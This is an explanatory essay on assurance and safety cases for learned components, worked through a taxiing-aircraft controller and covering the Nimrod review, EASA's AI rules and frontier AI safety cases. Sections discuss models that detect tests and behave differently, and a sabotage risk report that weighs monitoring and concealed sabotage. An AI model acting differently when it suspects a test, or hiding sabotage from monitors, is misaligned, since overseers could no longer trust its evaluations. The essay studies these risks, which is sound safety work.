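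### Systems that can tell they are being tested

All this retesting relies on a component behaving in tests as it will in service. Even an unchanged component can behave differently in service if it responds to signs that it is being tested. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and use their full pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed.

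Training can make a learned component behave differently under test, without anyone programming it to, if tests look different from ordinary use. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reported that Anthropic's new model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. According to the article, Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

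If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, failure-free tests limit only the chance of failure in situations that look like tests. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, which would normally support a bound of one failure in 1,000. If it detects a test in 90% of the trials, only 300 are evidence about how it behaves otherwise, and the bound weakens to one in 100. Even this is optimistic, because the 300 may be unusual in other ways, and the assessor may not know which ones they are. If the model detects every test, the trials support no bound on its behaviour in service.

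A model whose output mentions a possible test may not behave differently because of it. Researchers can check by giving the model the same task with and without the signs of a test, or by suppressing the internal features that seem to respond to those signs. A difference in behaviour would show a problem. If they find no difference, they must still consider whether the version without the signs was convincing. Training the model to leave out mentions of tests would make matters worse, since it could remove the visible warning while the model's behaviour still depended on signs of a test.

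Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of ordinary use, which helps. But a test of dangerous behavior usually has to differ from real use in some way, because nobody wants to give the model a real chance to cause the harm. Monitoring the system in service avoids this problem, but it provides evidence only after people have begun to rely on the system.

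## How is the evidence combined into one decision?

An operator who wants to put a learned steering controller on a real aircraft might have simulation results, a hazard analysis, a proof about the guard, brake tests and service records for the sensors. Each covers a different part of the safety question, but somebody has to make one yes-or-no decision about using the controller. An assurance case is a structured argument that links such evidence, through subclaims, to a top claim, such as that the system is acceptably safe.

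Engineers call an assurance case a safety case when its top claim is about safety. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose an explicit structure for these cases, expect a finished case to establish how safe the system is, which a failure rate can express, and how confident the assessor can be in that rate. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty.

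### A small case for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose the operator wants to try the learned controller on the taxiways of one airport, in dry weather and daylight. A guard brakes if the aircraft gets too close to the edge of the pavement. The guard locates the aircraft using satellite navigation and an airport map instead of the controller's camera, but it shares a speed sensor with the controller. The operator's target for the trial is that the aircraft leaves the pavement no more than once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the rate allowed for major failures on an airliner.

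```
CLAIM A: The aircraft leaves the pavement at most once in 10,000 hours.

ARGUMENT: It leaves only if the guard misses an unsafe action by the
  controller, or if a fault in the shared speed sensor defeats both.

  CLAIM B: The controller proposes an unsafe action once in 100 hours.
     Evidence: 10,000 simulated hours, with 100 unsafe actions

  CLAIM C: The guard misses at most one unsafe action in 1,000.
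     Evidence: a proof about its program, brake tests, and 3,000
     staged unsafe actions without a miss

  CLAIM D: The speed sensor fails dangerously at most twice in
  100,000 hours.
     Evidence: the manufacturer's service records

  CLAIM E: The aircraft has no other way to leave the pavement.
     Evidence: hazard analyses by two separate teams
```

Claims B, C and D are combined into a failure rate. Unsafe actions get past the guard at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the sensor fault adds 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The total is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one departure in 33,000 hours, which meets the target with some margin.

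Claim E is easy to leave out because it adds nothing to the sum. But without it, the aircraft could still leave the pavement even if the other three claims were true, for instance because the nose wheel jammed. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of condition a side-claim. They expect the argument at each step to be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true.

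### Looking for reasons the argument could be wrong

A defeater is a claim that expresses a doubt about some part of the case. The doubt can be about another claim, a piece of evidence or the argument that connects them. Here are some defeaters for the taxiing aircraft.

| Defeater | Target | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| A shadow could mislead the controller and the guard together | C | Refutes it: the guard doesn't use the camera |
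| The aircraft needs more room to stop on wet pavement | C | Limits the trial to dry pavement and measures the brakes there |
| Real images differ from simulated ones, so unsafe actions may be more common | B | Runs the controller on recordings from real taxiing and compares its errors |
| Building work could make the airport map wrong | C | Has staff check the map each morning, and accepts the risk of changes during the day |
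| Neither team thought of some other cause | E | Accepts it as a remaining doubt |

Bloomfield and Rushby want every defeater in a finished case to be either refuted or explicitly accepted as a residual risk. A refutation can itself have defeaters. For example, the staff who check the map might compare it with a plan that is also out of date. The team keeps refuted defeaters on file so that a later assessor with the same worry can see the answer.

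That record is particularly useful when the system changes. If the operator extends the trial into winter, the defeater about wet pavement is open again. A new version of the controller reopens every defeater that the team answered by testing the old version, but the answer about shadows still holds as long as the guard doesn't use the camera.

### What doubt does to the number

The figure of 3 × 10⁻⁵ assumes that the argument is right. Suppose an assessor who has read the whole case, including its accepted defeaters, thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong in a way that leaves the guard useless. Every unsafe action by the controller would then take the aircraft off the pavement, at a rate of about 10⁻² per hour. Weighting the two possibilities gives an expected rate of

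0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁵) + 0.05 × 10⁻² ≈ 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The case now misses its target by a factor of five, and doubt about the argument accounts for about 95% of the total. More tests of the controller would barely help, because the 100 unsafe actions in 10,000 hours already put its rate of unsafe actions between about 0.8 and 1.2 per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. Even if further tests established the rate exactly, the expected figure would still lie between 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ and 6.3 × 10⁻⁴. The table shows what other changes would do.

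| Change | Expected departures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Guard misses one unsafe action in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| No sensor faults | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Doubt about the argument falls from 5% to 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Controller proposes a tenth as many unsafe actions | 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last row supports the trustworthiness view, which is that the learned part itself needs assurance. If the guard turns out to be useless, the controller's own behaviour is the only protection left, so a better controller helps a great deal, whereas measuring the same one more precisely helps little.

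Testing the complete system, with the guard switched on and a pilot ready to brake, would also reduce the doubt. The aircraft would almost certainly complete 300 hours without needing the pilot if the argument is right, but would have only about a 5% chance of doing so if the guard is useless. A clean run of 300 hours would therefore cut the doubt from 5% to about 0.3% and the expected rate to about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target. But the run reduces only doubts about problems it could have exposed. For example, if no building work took place during the 300 hours, the assessor would have learned nothing about what happens when the map is wrong.

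The result also depends on how badly the guard would perform if the argument were wrong. If a mistake in the argument would leave the guard missing one unsafe action in ten, instead of all of them, the expected rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ even with the original 5% doubt. An assessor should therefore ask, for each accepted defeater, how many unsafe actions the guard would miss if the defeater were true.

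To meet the strictest aviation target, 10⁻⁹ per hour, with the same controller, the chance that the guard is useless would have to be below one in ten million. Nobody can justify that much confidence in a single argument about a single guard. This is a good reason to use several layers of protection, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, provided that one mistaken assumption can't defeat them all.

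### The Nimrod safety case

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, and they can easily collect evidence for a conclusion they already believe. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot-air duct. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

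Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards in the safety case "open" and another 30% "unclassified". He found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger from the duct and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

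The Nimrod review is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, and that a long service record can encourage people to stop looking for hazards. It is weaker evidence against safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them, but recommended making them shorter, having the people who operate the equipment write them, and calling them "risk cases" so that their authors would concentrate on what could go wrong.

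In 2011 Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, objected more broadly that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She argued that they should try to show that the system is unsafe, early enough to change the design, because a safety case written after the design is complete can do little except justify it. Leveson also pointed out that hardly anyone had tested whether safety cases make systems safer.

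### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger, naming complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They say that people often use assurance cases less sceptically than the two would like. In response, they propose a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, which includes both defeaters and deductive arguments.

The method also limits the author to five kinds of argument step, so that a reviewer knows what to check in each. In the taxiing case, they would work like this:

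- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe to taxi" becomes "leaves the pavement at most once in 10,000 hours".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as one claim for each taxiway.
- Calculation derives a figure from other figures, such as the 3 × 10⁻⁵.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another that should be equivalent, as when a rate in simulation stands for a rate on the airfield.
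- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the test or analysis that supports it.

Substitution needs particular attention here because the test result is that the guard stopped the aircraft in 3,000 staged runs, while the useful claim is that it would do so on the airfield. Bloomfield and Rushby want assessors to ask how much the evidence raises their confidence in the useful claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. If the test equipment gave the guard the aircraft's true position in every run, the guard would have passed even with a broken satellite receiver, so the runs would be no evidence about the receiver.

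They also let authors reverse the whole argument by stating that the system is unsafe and trying to refute that claim. This answers part of Leveson's objection. Critics can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

Assurance 2.0 would have made the Nimrod case harder to present as complete, because an open hazard is a defeater that nobody has refuted. But a team in a hurry could still have accepted all the hazards as residual risks. Under Assurance 2.0, the conclusion must also be "indefeasible", meaning that the assessors cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. Whether a conclusion meets this standard depends on how much the assessors know and how hard they try to think of such information. People who believe that 30 years of flying has proved an aircraft safe may find the standard very easy to meet.

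There is little evidence about whether assurance cases work in practice. For NASA in 2017, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 published sources and interviewed about a dozen practitioners. They found plausible benefits, such as making assumptions visible, but the support came mostly from experience and opinion. A controlled comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and companies don't build the same aircraft both with and without an assurance case.

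Also in 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence in an assurance argument could produce implausible results, and found little evidence that any of them could be trusted in practice. The 5% in the taxiing example has the same weakness, because no experiment produced it. The calculation still helps show which doubts matter most, but a regulator shouldn't treat 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ as a measurement.

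### What European aviation rules cover

Aviation authorities have not yet decided what evidence they will accept for a learned part. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, explain that under existing standards, developers work from requirements, whereas a learned part gets its behaviour from data. Meanwhile, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has handled individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the normal rules don't fit. EASA reported in 2023 that it was already applying its draft guidance on AI through special conditions.

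EASA (2026) outlined its plans for general rules to a conference of aviation authorities in September. It sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems can decide and act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they address Levels 1 and 2 and two kinds of machine learning, supervised (from labelled examples) and unsupervised (from unlabelled examples). EASA deferred reinforcement learning, generative AI and systems that reason from explicit knowledge.

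The proposal offers no clear route for a component that keeps learning in service. It builds on guidance from March 2024, which covers only models that developers freeze before approval. The learned taxiing controller could therefore be in scope if the developer trained it on labelled images, froze it and kept a pilot in charge, but not if it kept adjusting itself on the aircraft.

The proposed rules were not in force by the autumn of 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal is due to apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

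For a learned part, EASA wants what it calls learning assurance. Werner and colleagues describe this as everything a developer does to find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the part performs as well as required. The developer has to define the learned part's operating conditions in more detail than the whole system's, then use that definition to check that the training data are complete and representative. EASA sets these objectives but doesn't prescribe methods. Werner and colleagues propose some methods, but acknowledge that these meet only some of the objectives and would not be enough for a complete assurance case.

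EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on how much people rely on the AI. It told the conference that a software tool may need no approval of its own if someone fully and independently checks its output. If people use the output unchecked in safety work, the tool would need approval at a level that matches the risk. The reasoning behind a guard is similar.

EASA (2026) released further draft guidance in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems, including operations where the human user is remote or absent. A developer can use reinforcement learning to train a controller by trial and error in a simulator and then freeze it before service, so guidance on this method does not necessarily cover controllers that keep learning in service.

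An unsigned blog post, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes another idea in the June draft. If a developer shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the required level of assurance by one step, though never where a failure could be catastrophic. This would take into account that people can also die because a useful system was refused. It would also make approval depend on a comparison with human performance, which takes a long time to establish when accidents are rare, as has been the case with driverless cars.

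Developers also need a technical standard that shows how to meet the rules. The European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing one together, under the numbers ED-324 and ARP6983. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

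### Nuclear regulation in Britain

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (March 2026), a consultancy report to Britain's nuclear regulator, distinguishes systems that learn only before use from those that continue to learn in service. For systems that continue to learn, an assurance case would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. Adelard considers this "likely to be infeasible in most cases" and assumes in most of the report that learning has stopped before the system enters service.

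Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before focusing on the AI component, partly because developers rarely specify fully what the AI should do. It also warns that operators may have to recognise when the AI is going wrong and step in, so designers have to give them a realistic way to do both.

This advice closely matches Bloomfield and Rushby's, but it isn't independent support because Bloomfield co-founded Adelard. It is also advice to the regulator, not a rule. The objection to continuous learning is still persuasive for a component that could learn almost anything, but less so for an adaptive controller with a proved limit on its gain or a component behind a guard whose proof holds for any command.

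### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to use safety cases as well. Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out the main kinds of argument in 2024. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it would behave safely even if it could cause one.

Inability is the easiest of these to support. If experts try hard to get a model to carry out a dangerous task and all fail, that is reasonable evidence that other people would too. But the argument no longer holds once a model can do the task, and developers then have to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour. A case based on safeguards has much the same structure as the taxiing case, with monitoring software as the guard. It also has the same weakness, because a small doubt about whether the monitoring works can outweigh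 everything else. A case based on behaviour depends heavily on tests that the model may recognise as tests.

In 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage the company's work or other people's. The report combined evidence that the model had no consistent harmful goals, that it was not good at hiding complicated sabotage, and that monitoring would probably catch an attempt. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR, an outside research group, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but not with every argument for it. Google DeepMind committed in 2025 to reviewing a safety case before it releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability.

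These cases rarely state a failure rate, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate one for sabotage or misuse. Bloomfield and Rushby criticised the safety frameworks they had examined in 2024 for relying on weak evidence, such as attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and for trying to reduce risk by adjusting the model itself, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They pointed out that the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what system it will become part of, so whoever builds that system has to do the hazard analysis. An airport operator who wanted to use such a model to direct taxiing aircraft would need a separate case for that use, whatever the developer had already shown.
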